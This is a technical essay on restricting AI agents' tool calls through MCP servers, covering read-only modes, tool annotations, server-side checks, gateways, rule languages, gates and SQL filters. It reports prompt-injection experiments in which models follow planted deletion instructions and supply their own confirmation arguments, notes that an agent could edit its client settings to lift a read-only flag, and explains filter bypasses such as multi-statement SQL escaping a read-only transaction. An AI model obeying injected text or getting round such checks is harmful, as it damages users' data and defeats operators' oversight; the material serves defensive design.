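A read-only mode, which leaves out every write tool, is the bluntest way to restrict a tool set, but it is enough for many tasks. For example, an agent that answers questions about orders doesn't need to change them. According to the documentation for GitHub's server, read-only mode overrides every other setting, so the server skips write tools even if the user has requested them by name (GitHub, 2026).

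Supabase's read-only mode switches off 11 tools, including those that create projects, delete branches and apply changes to a database's structure. But the same method doesn't work for `execute_sql`, because one tool both reads and writes, and removing it would also remove the reading. Supabase keeps the tool and runs its statements as a database user who may only read. (Other servers inspect the text of the SQL statement instead, which is much less reliable.)

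GitHub faces the same difficulty wherever it combines several operations in one tool. Its `actions_run_trigger` tool takes a `method` argument that selects what to do with an automated workflow, so an operator can't permit one method and forbid the others by choosing tools. GitHub can still offer a read-only mode because it keeps reading and writing in separate tools, here `actions_get` and `actions_run_trigger`.

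The server enforces these read-only modes, but on GitHub's and Supabase's remote servers the client turns them on. GitHub's server checks for an HTTP header or an address ending in `/readonly`, and Supabase's checks for `read_only=true` in the address. Anyone who can edit the client's settings, possibly including the agent, can remove the restriction. GitHub advises users to remove the flag or header if write tools don't work.

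A read-only mode of this type protects well against an agent that picks the wrong tool, but poorly against one that changes its own configuration. An operator who wants more protection can put the restriction in the credential, which the agent can't edit. Classmethod's article recommends combining GitHub's mode with a token that has limited permissions. Only about 17% of GitHub's users turn the mode on, according to a March post by Model Context Protocol (2026).

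### Annotations

MCP lets a server attach annotations to a tool, which are short labels for clients to read. Four of them describe what the tool does:

| Annotation | What it claims when true | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call has no further effect | False |
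| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems | True |

A client should cautiously assume that an unlabelled tool writes and destroys data and reaches the outside world. But a label doesn't change what the tool's code does, and MCP's maintainers write in the March post that annotations "aren't enforcement". A server can mark a tool as read-only and still delete the user's files with it.

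Most clients don't act on the warning either. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 41 open-source clients and agent toolkits in their default settings. In 39 of them, marking a tool as destructive made no difference. Some of these ask the user before the call whether or not the tool is marked, and the rest run it without asking. A false label can also do harm, because VS Code doesn't ask the user before running tools marked read-only.

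Yao and colleagues also set up a small server whose `delete_note` tool had a destructive annotation and no other protection. The list of notes that the agent read contained a planted instruction to delete a second note. They ran five low-cost models through four agent toolkits. One model never tried the planted deletion. The other four tried it 180 times and succeeded every time.

Many labels are also missing or have no effect. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) collected the annotations of 98,291 tools on public servers. About 66% had a value for `destructiveHint`, but the hint doesn't apply to tools marked read-only, which left only 12.9% of all tools with a value that applied. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) studies servers whose plain-language descriptions don't match their code, and recommends that developers disclose every tool that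 changes data.

An annotation helps block an action only when the server's own code acts on it. In read-only mode, GitHub's server removes every tool whose `readOnlyHint` isn't true, so it enforces a label that is only advice to a client. The mode is only as reliable as the labels. If a developer mistakenly labels a write tool as read-only, the tool stays available, which is why Classmethod's article suggests testing the version one intends to use.

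An argument that the model fills in is no safer than a label. Levelbrook's server previews a change first and makes it only when the model repeats the call with `dry_run` set to false. The model is supposed to ask the employee before the second call. The preview is useful and once caught a mistaken correction of $48,000, but the second call contains no proof that anyone agreed. In another test by Yao and colleagues, the deletion tool required a confirmation argument. The models supplied it themselves in 127 of 169 attempts, although the planted text never mentioned the argument.

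### What narrow tools cost

Every tool's definition takes up space in the model's input, so replacing one general tool with 40 narrow ones takes up much more. Stripe gives this as the reason for its general tools, which open up much of its API "without increasing the context window unnecessarily". GitHub merged its project management tools into three and cut their token use by about 23,000, or half. A long list can also make tools harder to use. Levelbrook's first version had more than 40 tools, and the author found the later set of 22 much more usable.

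The bigger drawback is that narrow tools handle only the tasks their designers foresaw. Before Levelbrook's project, the company had an administration page with fixed forms, which handled about 60% of cases. The rest included cases like a contract signed by the wrong entity, where someone had to move three later records to a different parent. The new tools covered enough of these to cut first-level support's reliance on engineers by about 70%, but some cases still need an engineer.

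The shop would soon have the same experience. One customer has closed the card used to buy the mug and wants the refund sent to a bank account. Another would accept $5 for a scratch and keep the mug. `refund_item` can do neither, so staff will ask for a tool that can. If the developers add an amount parameter for the scratched mug and a recipient parameter for the closed card, they bring back two of the misuses that the narrow tool had ruled out. After a few more requests, the refund tool will have become a general payment tool again.

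Some users need a general tool. A developer designing a database has to run SQL that nobody could have listed in advance, so Supabase offers `execute_sql`. But for security, Supabase advises using the server for development and testing, keeping it away from production data, and never giving it to customers. The agent then has broad powers only over data the company can do without.

The shop can't use that solution, because refunds involve real money. It could leave the closed-card case to staff, since such cases are rare and a mistake would send money to the wrong person. Partial refunds for scratches are probably too common for staff to handle. A separate tool could offer three fixed sums, such as $2, $5 and $10, so the agent couldn't enter an amount of its own. If the shop wants the agent to negotiate freely, the tool needs an amount field, and the server has to check the amount on every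 call.

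## Checking each call before it runs

Suppose the shop lets the agent negotiate refunds with `issue_refund`, which takes an order number and an amount in whole cents, and gives refunds for up to 60 days. The check on each call could look like this:

```
issue_refund(token, raw_arguments):
    # If anything fails before "commit": undo, log the error, refuse.

    customer = verify(token)                      # identify the caller
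    args = parse(raw_arguments, refund_schema)    # turn text into typed values
    order_id = standard_form(args.order_id)       # one spelling per order
    cents = args.amount_cents

    begin transaction
        order = find_and_lock(order_id, customer) # read the current state
        left = order.paid - order.refunded - order.pending

        allowed = false                           # refuse unless the rules permit
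        if cents > 0 and cents <= left and order.age_days <= 60:
            allowed = true
            refund_id = reserve(order, cents)

        log(customer, order_id, cents, left, allowed)
    commit

    if not allowed: return refusal
    result = pay(order.card, cents, refund_id)    # execute the checked values
    log(refund_id, result)
    return result
```

As in `refund_item`, the token identifies the customer. When Liu removed the identity check from a setup that had blocked all 18 scripted violations, four of them got through.

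The server parses the model's text arguments into typed values, here a short string and a whole number, and refuses the call if a field is missing, undeclared or of the wrong type. Some programming languages compare numbers with text without raising an error, so a rule that runs on unparsed arguments can pass for the wrong reason. The amount is in whole cents because computers store most decimal fractions only approximately.

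A schema check alone can miss most unsafe calls. *ToolContractGate* (2026) tests a gate that compares each call with a trusted description of the tool, using 35 unsafe and 10 safe calls. The full gate flagged all 35 unsafe calls, while checking only the schema caught 8.

Before the server looks up the order, it converts the order number to a standard form, such as capital letters without spaces. Suppose the shop also keeps a list of orders under investigation for fraud and refuses refunds on them. If the rule compared the number with the list exactly as the agent wrote it, an unusual spelling might not match, but a more tolerant database search could still find the order, and the refund could go through. Converting the number first means the rule and the search use the same spelling.

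The rules start from `allowed = false`, so a case that nobody thought of ends in a refusal. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a runtime with the opposite default, for agents on a user's own computer. It refuses malformed calls and unknown tools, then checks the rest against several layers of rules. If no rule matches and the tool isn't marked as needing confirmation, the call runs. This spares the user many prompts. But if a developer adds a tool that writes files and forgets both the rule and the mark, the agent can use it freely in any mode without its own rule against such tools.

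When the server pays, it uses the same `cents` value that it checked and the card from the order record. A common mistake is to check the parsed values and then forward the original text to the backend, which may parse it differently.

The server logs its decision before any money moves. If it logged only afterwards, a crash between the refund and the log entry could leave the refund unrecorded. Jin and colleagues require a similar order in their runtime, where every call that runs must leave a record of the decision, the start and the outcome, in that order.

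### State that changes after the check

A customer writes to the shop twice, and two copies of the agent handle the messages at the same time. Both request $18.50 for the mug. If the server has no lock, both calls can read the order, find $18.50 left and pass, and the shop pays $37. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use error, in which a program checks a condition and acts on the result after the condition has changed.

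In the pseudocode, the lock makes the second call wait until the first has reserved its $18.50, and the second call then finds nothing left. The server can't include the payment provider in its own database transaction, so it reserves the amount first and pays afterwards. If the provider doesn't answer, the server can't tell whether the money moved. It keeps the amount reserved and repeats the request with the same refund ID, so a provider that supports such IDs can recognise the repeat and pay only once.

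Agents widen the gap between check and use because they often look something up in one call and act on it in a later one, with the model working in between. *Mind the Gap* (2025) proposes three remedies. The first rewrites the prompt to make the agent less likely to plan a risky sequence of calls. The second halts the agent at any pair of calls that GPT-4o had labelled as risky. The third fuses the two tools into one, so that the model has no turn between check and use. According to a survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), combining the three lowered the share of runs with a check-to-use error from 12% to 8% on a benchmark of 66 tasks.

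The gain is modest, perhaps because two of the remedies depend on a model's judgement. The refund tool was designed from the start to have the server recheck the order in the same call that issues the refund, so it doesn't matter how long ago the agent looked at the order.

The lock protects only data that the shop controls. If an employee issues a refund on the payment provider's own website, the shop's database may not show it yet. Only the provider can then refuse the second payment.

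### When a gateway checks a copy

A similar gap opens when one program checks a value and another acts on it. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) lets a tool mark arguments for clients to copy into HTTP headers. If the shop marked `amount_cents`, a gateway could stop refunds above $50 without reading the message body. The specification allows this for whole numbers but not decimals, which is another reason to count in cents. But as with the tool name, the two copies may not match, so the gateway could approve a small amount in the header while the server refunds a larger amount given in the body.

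The specification therefore requires any server that processes the body to compare the two copies and reject the request if they differ, or if the client left out a header for a value in the body. With that comparison in place, a gateway that checks the header has in effect checked the body too. In Liu's test, five of the 18 violations got through without the header check. Older versions of the protocol don't require the comparison, so a gateway that relies on headers should also reject requests that declare an older version or no version.

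Model Context Protocol's *HTTP Standardization*, the proposal that introduced these headers, warns that their values come from the tool call's arguments, which a model or a malicious client may have influenced. A matching header shows only that the gateway and the server used the same number. The gateway can safely refuse a refund if the amount in the header is too high, but the server must still check whether this customer is owed the money.

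### Handler, dispatcher or gateway

The refund check runs in the tool's handler, the function that does the tool's work. The same check could run in a dispatcher, the part of the server that receives every call and picks the handler, or in a gateway in front of several servers.

| Place | Rules that fit well there | How a call can miss the check |
|---|---|---|
| Handler | Rules that need the backend's current state, such as what is left on an order | A developer adds a tool and forgets its check |
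| Dispatcher | Rules for every tool on the server, such as identity, schema and which tools are switched on | Other code calls the handler directly, for instance a debugging page |
| Gateway | Rules that many servers share | The client connects to a server directly |

Only the handler can easily lock the order, then check and reserve the amount, in one piece of code. But if its checks were all in handlers, a company with dozens of servers would have to repeat the common rules in each one.

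The internal MCP servers at Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, all began as read-only. There were more than a dozen by the time employees asked for tools that could change things. Roe-Meschke and Johnson's *WriteGuard* describes the shared layer of controls that Cloudflare built in response, which now works across 27 servers. Putting the controls into every server would have taken more work and led to inconsistent behaviour. Cloudflare also decided against relying on the client, because clients differ and users can switch such controls off.

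WriteGuard gives each tool one of four risk tiers and an on/off switch. On the server for GitLab, where Cloudflare's engineers keep their code, the settings work like this:

- Reading a proposed code change is in the read-only tier. The call passes through unchanged.
- Commenting on the change is a contained write. WriteGuard adds a label to the comment naming the agent, lets the call run and logs it.
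- Merging the change into the main code is critical, since a merge usually triggers a deployment. Cloudflare has switched this tool off for agents, so WriteGuard blocks the call before the handler runs and logs the attempt.

An agent at Cloudflare works with the permissions of the employee it acts for. WriteGuard identifies the client and session as well as the employee. Roe-Meschke and Johnson explain why with a hypothetical engineer, Joe, whose agents close thousands of tickets in one afternoon while he closes others by hand. The ticket system lists every change under Joe's name, so finding the agent at fault takes half an hour.

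WriteGuard would make that agent much easier to find, but might not stop it. The settings in the post control whether a tool is available, but don't restrict its arguments or the number of calls. Closing a single ticket is an ordinary contained write. In the shop, this kind of layer could switch `issue_refund` off, but the handler would still have to enforce the limit on each refund.

WriteGuard also sends its log entries in the background, after removing secret values, so that the agent doesn't have to wait. A crash at the wrong moment might therefore lose an entry. That is probably fine for comments on code but less so for payments. Cloudflare is running a private beta partly to find out what guarantees customers need for the log.

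Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which was in public preview in April 2026, is a gateway with finer rules. It checks every call, including its arguments, before the server receives it, then allows the call, denies it or requires approval. Operators write the rules in YAML, a plain text format, or in the rule languages Rego or Cedar. A rule could cap refunds at $50, but it could not limit them to the amount left on order A-1042 unless the gateway had access to the shop's records. Typical rules add less than a millisecond per call in Microsoft's measurements, so speed is hardly a reason to leave the check out.

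The toolkit's log is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before. Anyone who alters an old entry breaks the chain from that point on.

### Rule languages

A few rules can stay in ordinary code. When there are many, it helps to keep them separate from the program, in a language simple enough for people to read and other software to analyse.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, present one such language for agents. A rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it and sets conditions on the arguments. In simplified form, two rules for the shop might be:

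```
allow  issue_refund  when amount_cents <= 5000
forbid issue_refund  when order_id in orders_under_investigation
```

Progent checks a tool's forbid rules first and then its allow rules. It lets a call run only if no forbid rule matches and at least one allow rule does.

The conditions are simple enough that an SMT solver can compare two versions of the rules. An SMT solver is a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Here it looks for a call that the new version permits and the old one doesn't. If the shop lowers the refund limit from $50 to $40, no such call exists, and the change is a narrowing. If the shop raises it to $60, the solver finds one, such as a refund of $55, and the change is an expansion.

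Progent needs this comparison because a language model writes its rules. The model drafts them from the user's task and revises them as the agent gets more information. Narrowings take effect at once, but expansions need approval, so injected text that misleads the model can't expand the agent's permissions unnoticed. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, Progent reduced the attack success rate of an agent running GPT-4o from 39.9% to 1.0%, even when every expansion was approved automatically. Without revisions, the initial rules reduced it to 2.5%. When people reviewed the rules, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of the revisions were expansions that needed their review.

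However, Progent's conditions refer only to the call's arguments. They can't directly express the shop's most important rule, `cents <= left`, because `left` comes from the database. The model could read the order and write "at most 1850" into a new rule, but then the limit depends on the model copying it correctly.

Cedar, which Amazon Web Services developed for authorisation in general, handles this better. A Cedar rule concerns who may do what to which target, and under what conditions. The server looks up the order and passes its details to Cedar together with the request:

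```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issueRefund", resource)
when {
  resource.customer == principal &&
  context.amount_cents > 0 &&
  context.amount_cents <= resource.left_cents
};
```

Here the principal is the customer and the resource is the order. *Cedar* (2024) reports that the language's designers modelled it in the proof assistant Lean and proved important properties of the design. Operators can also use software to check that a rewritten set of rules grants the same permissions as the old one. Neither the proofs nor this check can detect that the shop misunderstood its own refund policy when it wrote the original rules.

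*AgentSpec* (2025) presents a rule language built into LangChain, a toolkit for developing agents. It intercepts the function that carries out the agent's steps, so it enforces its rules on the client side. Users can write a rule's tests by hand or have a language model generate them as Python code. A generated test runs without calling a model, but if the model misunderstood the rule when it wrote the test, the test will repeat that mistake every time it runs.

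Progent can likewise run as a library inside the agent's program. It can also run as a proxy in front of the MCP servers, which requires no change to the agent but misses any tool built into it. Either way, each Progent rule applies to a single call in isolation, whereas the language FORGE, from *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), also covers rules that depend on earlier calls.

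### When the check itself fails

A check can break, for example because the database is down or a rule refers to a field that some orders don't have. The check fails closed if the server then refuses the call, and fails open if the call runs anyway.

The refund tool fails closed, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. While the database is down, nobody gets a refund. The shop can accept this because staff can pay customers later, whereas money sent to the wrong person is hard to get back. Failing open keeps the service running, which may be better when the check prevents only a minor nuisance. But anyone who finds an input that crashes a check that fails open can use that input to bypass it.

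When a Cedar rule causes an error, Cedar leaves that rule out of its decision, according to *How We Built Cedar* (2024). If it was a permit rule, Cedar will probably deny the call. If it was a forbid rule, its prohibition no longer applies, and a permit rule elsewhere can let the call through. The shop can reduce this risk by putting its conditions into the permit rule, as in the example above, and by having the server refuse the call whenever Cedar reports an error.

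### Four gates for an airline agent

Checking each call can help or hinder an agent, depending on the tools. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested such checks on the airline part of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers. The model has to follow a written airline policy, but the tools don't enforce it. For example, the cancellation tool will cancel any existing booking, even one that the policy says the customer can't cancel.

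With gpt-4o-mini as the agent, 78% of the observed failures were silent. The database ended up wrong, but no tool had returned an error, so the operator could not tell from the record that the run had failed.

Reddy and colleagues then put gates in front of the tools. A gate is a function that takes the tool's name, the arguments and the current state of the database and returns "allow" or "reject". It calls no model and changes nothing. If it rejects a call, the agent gets a reason and can try something else. There were four:

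- The cancellation gate tests whether the fare, timing, insurance and flown segments permit a cancellation.
- The baggage gate rejects updates that charge the wrong price for bags or remove bags against the policy.
- The passenger gate rejects any change to the number of passengers.
- The read-first gate rejects a change to a record that the agent hasn't read in the current session.

With gates, gpt-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 50 tasks with five attempts each. A repetition with 15 new attempts per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, solving 26% of the tasks on all five attempts, up from 8% without gates.

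If the gates caused the improvement, it should appear mainly in tasks where a gate rejected something. That happened in 26 of the 50 tasks, or 52%. Success rose by 19.2 percentage points in those tasks and by 5.0 points in the other 24:

0.52 × 19.2 + 0.48 × 5.0 = 10.0 + 2.4 = 12.4 points

So about four fifths of the gain came from tasks in which a gate intervened. The 5.0-point gain in the remaining tasks may well be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −5.0 to +14.2.

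For gpt-5.2, a much stronger model, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. Again, the gain came from the tasks where a gate fired. Success on those 18 tasks rose from 33.3% to 66.7%. This result is less certain, because nobody repeated the experiment and the confidence interval for the overall gain starts at 0.4 points. Both models are also older than today's, which may attempt fewer forbidden changes for the gates to correct.

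The gates differed greatly in quality. Reddy and colleagues compared each rejected call with the task's correct solution and counted the rejection as right if the solution didn't contain that call.

| Gate | Rejections | Right | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Read-first | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| Passenger | 9 | 9 | 100% |

The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42. It was as deterministic as the cancellation gate and consistently made the same mistake. In a trial with these four gates and a fifth candidate, the cancellation gate was the only one whose removal lowered the success rate.

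That gate also worked in a task where the customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Runs with gates solved this task 16 times out of 16, and runs without them solved it at most once in 16, because the gate checks the database instead of relying on what the customer says.

All four gates failed open. If a gate crashed, the software recorded the error and let the call run, so that bugs in the gates wouldn't block good calls. That makes sense in an experiment on success rates, but the shop's refund tool shouldn't fail open.

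Gates added little where the tools already enforced their own rules. The retail part of τ²-bench has such tools, and adding gates lowered the success rate on eight of its tasks from 62.5% to 57.8%. The drop may be due to chance, though much of it is explained by a bug in one gate, which rejected corrected calls that the tool would have accepted. On BFCL, a general benchmark for tool calls, the gate never fired in 200 tests. A developer who can change the tool should therefore put the rule inside it. A separate gate is most useful in front of a tool that someone else wrote.

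The 12.4-point gain is not a general estimate of what gates achieve. On eight tasks selected for this kind of failure, the gain from the same gates was 30 points. Reddy and colleagues also wrote the gates from the policy and tested them on the same tasks. Part of the gain may come from the reasons the gates gave the agent.

### Simple and careful checks compared

The airline agent wasn't trying to get around the gates. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) studied what happens when an attacker controls some of the text the agent reads. They built four monitors, which are programs that approve or refuse each call. The simplest is an allowlist of tools that ignores the arguments. The second adds naive checks of the arguments, and the third has hardened checks that catch unsafe arguments in many disguises. The fourth uses task-bound permissions,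 which allow only the actions the user's request calls for and restrict where confidential data may go.

In the first comparison, which involved no language model, Aljumaily and colleagues ran each monitor on 33 harmful calls. Many were disguised, for example by hiding an untrusted web address behind a trusted-looking one or by writing a number as text. The allowlist admitted 27, the naive checks 18, the hardened checks 6 and the task-bound permissions 1.

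Then they ran two real models as agents, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 156 attacks for each combination of model and monitor:

| Monitor | Harmful calls admitted (of 33, no model) | Attacks that succeeded, 1.5B model | Attacks that succeeded, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66% | 86% |
| Tool allowlist | 27 | 42% | 67% |
| Naive argument checks | 18 | 10% | 21% |
| Hardened argument checks | 6 | 9% | 22% |
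| Task-bound permissions | 1 | 1% | 8% |

With the task-bound monitor in place, the models still proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of the attacks, but the monitor stopped nearly all of these calls. Naive and hardened checks did about equally well here because these attacks didn't disguise their arguments.

Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a more persistent attacker that could make up to 25 attempts and vary its disguises. It succeeded in 85% of cases against naive checks, 31% against hardened checks and 8% against task-bound permissions. The simulations assume a formula for how often a model obeys injected text, but measurements on the 1.5B model contradicted it. Substituting the measured rates left the monitors' figures almost unchanged, but the discrepancy matters more for the defences inside the model. The paper's results on human approval are also simulated.

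Both Qwen models are small and older than the models agents use today, so the rates at which they obeyed attackers may not carry over. The count of 33 harmful calls doesn't depend on any model, but it does depend on the monitors' rules being complete. The task-bound permissions matched the definition of an authorised action used for scoring, which partly guarantees a good result. In a simulation with a fully compromised model, leaving out each rule with a probability of 20% raised the average harm from 0.69 to 1.62 on a scale of 10.

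The fourteen real attacks that got past the task-bound monitor were all on the same task. The agent was supposed to write a status report, and the attacker got it to write a false one. The call was permitted because it used the right tool and the right file. An email to a permitted recipient can likewise contain a link to a fraudulent website. More careful argument checks don't help, because the harm is in what the text means. The shop has the same problem when a customer says that an intact mug arrived broken.

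A server can catch some false content if it has its own source for the facts. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *ConfGuard*, describe an agent that orders maintenance for machines. A work order can falsely list a healthy machine as having three cycles left and still be well-formed and permitted. ConfGuard estimates the remaining life from sensor data, works out how urgent the maintenance should be and rejects an order that doesn't match. Injected text made the agent dispatch the wrong urgency at a rate of 0.29 when the prompt was the only defense, and zero with ConfGuard. False statements in other fields of the work order still got through because the check doesn't cover them.

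### Testing a gate

Developers can test a gate without a model, since it is ordinary code. They need a list of calls that must fail and a list of calls that must pass. For the shop, the calls that must fail would include a refund one cent above the remaining amount, a negative amount, another customer's order, an expired token, an undeclared field, and an otherwise valid refund while the database is down. The calls that must pass would include a refund of exactly the remaining amount and two partial refunds that add up to it.

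The list of calls that a gate must allow is easy to neglect. The gate in *ToolContractGate* allowed all ten of its safe calls, but ten are too few to rule out frequent false refusals. Even if they were a random sample of real safe calls, the false refusal rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence.

The lists themselves can have gaps, which developers can look for by switching off each check in turn and seeing whether any test fails. When the developers of that gate switched off the check of where a tool's description came from, all 35 unsafe calls still triggered the gate. None of the test calls had involved that check, so the tests had not shown whether it worked.

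A program can turn each call that must fail into hundreds of variants with different spellings, types and encodings, all of which must also fail. In simulations by Aljumaily and colleagues, 15% of single attacks succeeded against both naive and hardened checks. The two differed greatly only when the attacker varied the arguments, so a test without variants would have missed the difference. For the refund tool, the program can also send random series of calls, some at the same time, and check that the total refunded on an order never exceeds what the customer paid.

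Developers can also test a new rule by replaying old calls. *NOMOS* (2026), which presents a method for turning written policies into gates, runs each new rule over recordings of tasks that an agent completed successfully without gates. A rule that would have refused more than 90% of a tool's calls in those runs is probably wrong. In a set of telecom tasks, one rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same check refused none of 44 calls to another tool, which resumes a phone line, so the developers could keep it there. A successful run can still contain a call that broke the policy, so a person should look at the refusals before discarding a rule.

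Before enforcing a new rule, the shop can run the rule in shadow mode, where the gate records what the result would have been but lets every call through. This shows how the rule would affect real customers without refusing any of them. Shadow mode gives no protection, so the old rules have to stay in force in the meantime.

Once a rule is in force, someone should regularly sample the calls it refused and judge whether each refusal was right. The share of right refusals is the rule's precision, and the shop needs a separate figure for each rule. The four airline gates had a combined precision of 80%, even though the baggage gate was almost always wrong. Precision also doesn't measure the bad calls a rule let through, so the shop has to audit a sample of the refunds it paid as well.

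## Pattern matching on SQL, commands and file paths

The shop's tool server also lets the agent query its database. To check a refund, the server compares a number with an order. A query is harder to check because it is a small program in SQL, and its effects depend on how the database interprets it. If the agent should read data but never change it, the server can use a filter that examines the text of each query before the query runs and refuses any that looks like a write. Developers also use filters on shell commands and file paths, which other programs interpret in the same way.

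### From keyword search to parsing

Suppose a customer is looking for drop earrings, and the agent writes this query:

```sql
SELECT name, price FROM products
WHERE name LIKE '%drop earrings%' AND updated_at > '2026-01-01'
```

It changes nothing, so a good filter should allow it.

The weakest filter is a keyword search, which refuses any text that contains a forbidden word such as `drop`, `update` or `delete`. It refuses the earrings query because the product name contains "drop" and the column name `updated_at` contains "update". If a developer makes the search match only whole words, it allows the column name but still refuses the product name. The whole-word search also misses any database function whose name joins a forbidden word to another word with an underscore, because most software counts an underscore as part of a word.

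A prefix test checks only whether the text starts with `SELECT`, the SQL keyword for reading data. The earrings query passes, but so does any other text that starts with `SELECT`, whatever comes after it.

A regular expression is a compact notation for text patterns. If it has to match the whole input, it can describe the permitted queries character by character, such as a fixed query with a blank for the order number. That works for a handful of fixed queries, although the shop could then offer a narrow tool for each instead of accepting SQL. It doesn't work for SQL in general, because SQL allows queries inside queries to any depth, and a regular expression in the strict sense can't track unlimited nesting.

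A parser uses SQL's grammar to turn the text into a tree, so it can recognize "drop earrings" as quoted text and `updated_at` as a column. The server can then require that the tree contain exactly one statement, a `SELECT`. But a `SELECT` can still do harm. In the PostgreSQL (Postgres) database, it can include a subordinate statement that writes data. It can also call functions, some of which change settings or read files on the database's machine. Node.js Security's *How to Bypass Access Control in PostgreSQL in Simple PSQL MCP Server* describes a server whose read-only restriction failed because of such functions.

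The strongest filter is an allowlist of parsed elements. The server checks the whole tree and permits only the statement types, tables, functions and operators on its list. The earrings query runs if the list contains the elements it needs, which are one `SELECT`, one table, three columns and a few comparison operators. The server rejects any query that calls an unlisted function.

### When a filter is sound

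A filter is sound if every input it allows has only permitted effects when the backend executes it. Let F(x) be the filter's decision on an input x, let E(x, s) be the effects of executing x when the backend is in state s, and let P be the set of permitted effects. The condition is then:

F(x) = allow ⇒ E(x, s) ⊆ P, for every input x and every state s

For the shop's query tool, P might contain only reads of three tables. One counterexample shows that a filter is unsound, but passing a test can't show that it is sound, because there are infinitely many possible inputs.

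A filter that refuses everything is sound, so developers also have to watch for false refusals, which some languages make unavoidable. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no program can correctly decide, for every program in a general-purpose language, whether it has a particular kind of effect. The shell, which interprets commands typed into a terminal, has such a language, so a sound filter for arbitrary shell commands has to refuse some harmless ones.

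The most common way to lose soundness is a parser mismatch, in which the filter and the backend read the same input differently. For example, a filter may remove comments, which databases normally ignore, before it looks for forbidden words. But MySQL executes the contents of comments marked in a certain way, so the filter would discard text that the database goes on to run. MySQL also treats a double hyphen as the start of a comment only if whitespace follows it, while Postgres doesn't require the whitespace, so a filter written for one database can misjudge where a comment begins in the other.

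*laravel-mcp-safe-sql*, a MySQL filter on Packagist, copies MySQL's comment rules exactly because, according to its documentation, "every divergence is a bypass". The filter also refuses executable comments outright. Refusing anything ambiguous is often best, since an agent rarely has a good reason to use it.

Developers can avoid many mismatches between the filter and the database by using the database's own parser, in the same version as the database. They can also generate new SQL from the parsed tree and send that to the database instead of the agent's text. Then, even if the filter misreads the agent's text, the database receives the version that the filter checked, provided the code that generates the new SQL is correct.

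A filter can also parse an input correctly and still be wrong about what the input does. For example, `EXPLAIN` normally makes a database describe how it would execute a statement, without executing it. With one option added, the database also executes the statement, so the MySQL filter allows the plain form but refuses this one. A query's effects may also depend on the state of the database. If the allowlist permits a function by name and someone later changes what that function does, the same query will have a different effect.

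### What patterns do well

These difficulties arise because some languages have many ways to express the same effect. Many tool-call arguments aren't written in such a language, and a pattern can be enough to check them.

| Input | Test | What makes it reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for a refund | It equals one of four listed words | The list is complete |
| Order number | The whole text is a letter, a hyphen and one to eight digits | No text in this format can contain a command |
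| Address for an outgoing request | The host name, in standard form, equals a listed name | The server compares the complete name |
| Card number in a result | 13 to 19 digits with a valid check digit | Card companies fix the format |
| Command in a terminal | It is a known destructive command in its usual form | An agent that makes a mistake doesn't disguise it |

The server should extract the host name with the same library that will send the request, convert it to lower case and compare the whole name with the trusted names. Searching the address for a trusted name isn't enough, because the name can appear in a part of the address that doesn't determine where the request goes. If the response is a redirect, the server has to check the new address too.

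The last digit of a card number is a check digit computed from the others. A random series of digits has a one in ten chance of ending in a valid check digit, so checking it removes about 90% of the false alarms caused by long numbers. The check works well on results from the shop's order lookup, where the server's code sets the format of card numbers. It works less well on the query tool, because a query can rearrange the digits before they reach the filter.

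Filters for known destructive commands are useful mainly against accidents, because an agent that deletes the wrong folder by mistake usually writes the command in its ordinary form. In tests by Aljumaily and colleagues, even naive checks stopped most of the undisguised attacks. But a filter catches only the commands that someone thought to list. At PocketOS, it would have helped only if the list had included Railway's request for deleting a volume.

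As with lists of tools, a denylist lets through whatever its developer forgot or couldn't have known about. If a new database version adds a function that writes files, an existing allowlist would block it but an existing denylist would not.

An allowlist pattern has to match the whole input, and developers easily get this wrong. Many regular expression functions succeed if the pattern occurs anywhere in the text, so an order number followed by something quite different would pass. The `pattern` keyword in JSON Schema works this way as well. The developer has to add the marks for the beginning and the end of the text:

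```json
"order_id": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[A-Z]-[0-9]{1,8}$" }
```

In some programming languages, the end anchor `$` in a regular expression also matches just before a final line break, and in multi-line mode `^` and `$` match at the start and end of every line. A function that always requires the pattern to match the full text avoids both problems.

### The "read-only" database servers

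Developers have tried almost every kind of filter on SQL, because people often want an agent that can answer questions about a database but not change it. The resulting servers advertise a read-only mode but have a poor record of enforcing it.

The reference Postgres server, which Anthropic published in November 2024 as an example of an MCP server, ran the agent's SQL without examining it. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains that the server opened a read-only transaction, in which Postgres blocks writes, then sent the SQL to the database and rolled the transaction back.

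The server's code treated the text as one query, but the library that passed it to Postgres accepted several statements in one string. One statement could end the transaction, and Postgres then executed the rest with all the permissions of the server's account. An agent could send such a string because a chatbot user told it to run the string exactly as written, or because it had read that instruction in a text.

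The corrected server sends the text as a prepared statement, a form of request in which Postgres accepts only one statement, instead of checking it against a list of forbidden words. It also closes the connection after every call. The old server reused connections, so one caller could change a setting for other people's queries. Datadog Security Labs demonstrated this by setting a time limit of one millisecond, which made almost every useful query fail. A database account without write permission would have prevented the deletions but not this disruption.

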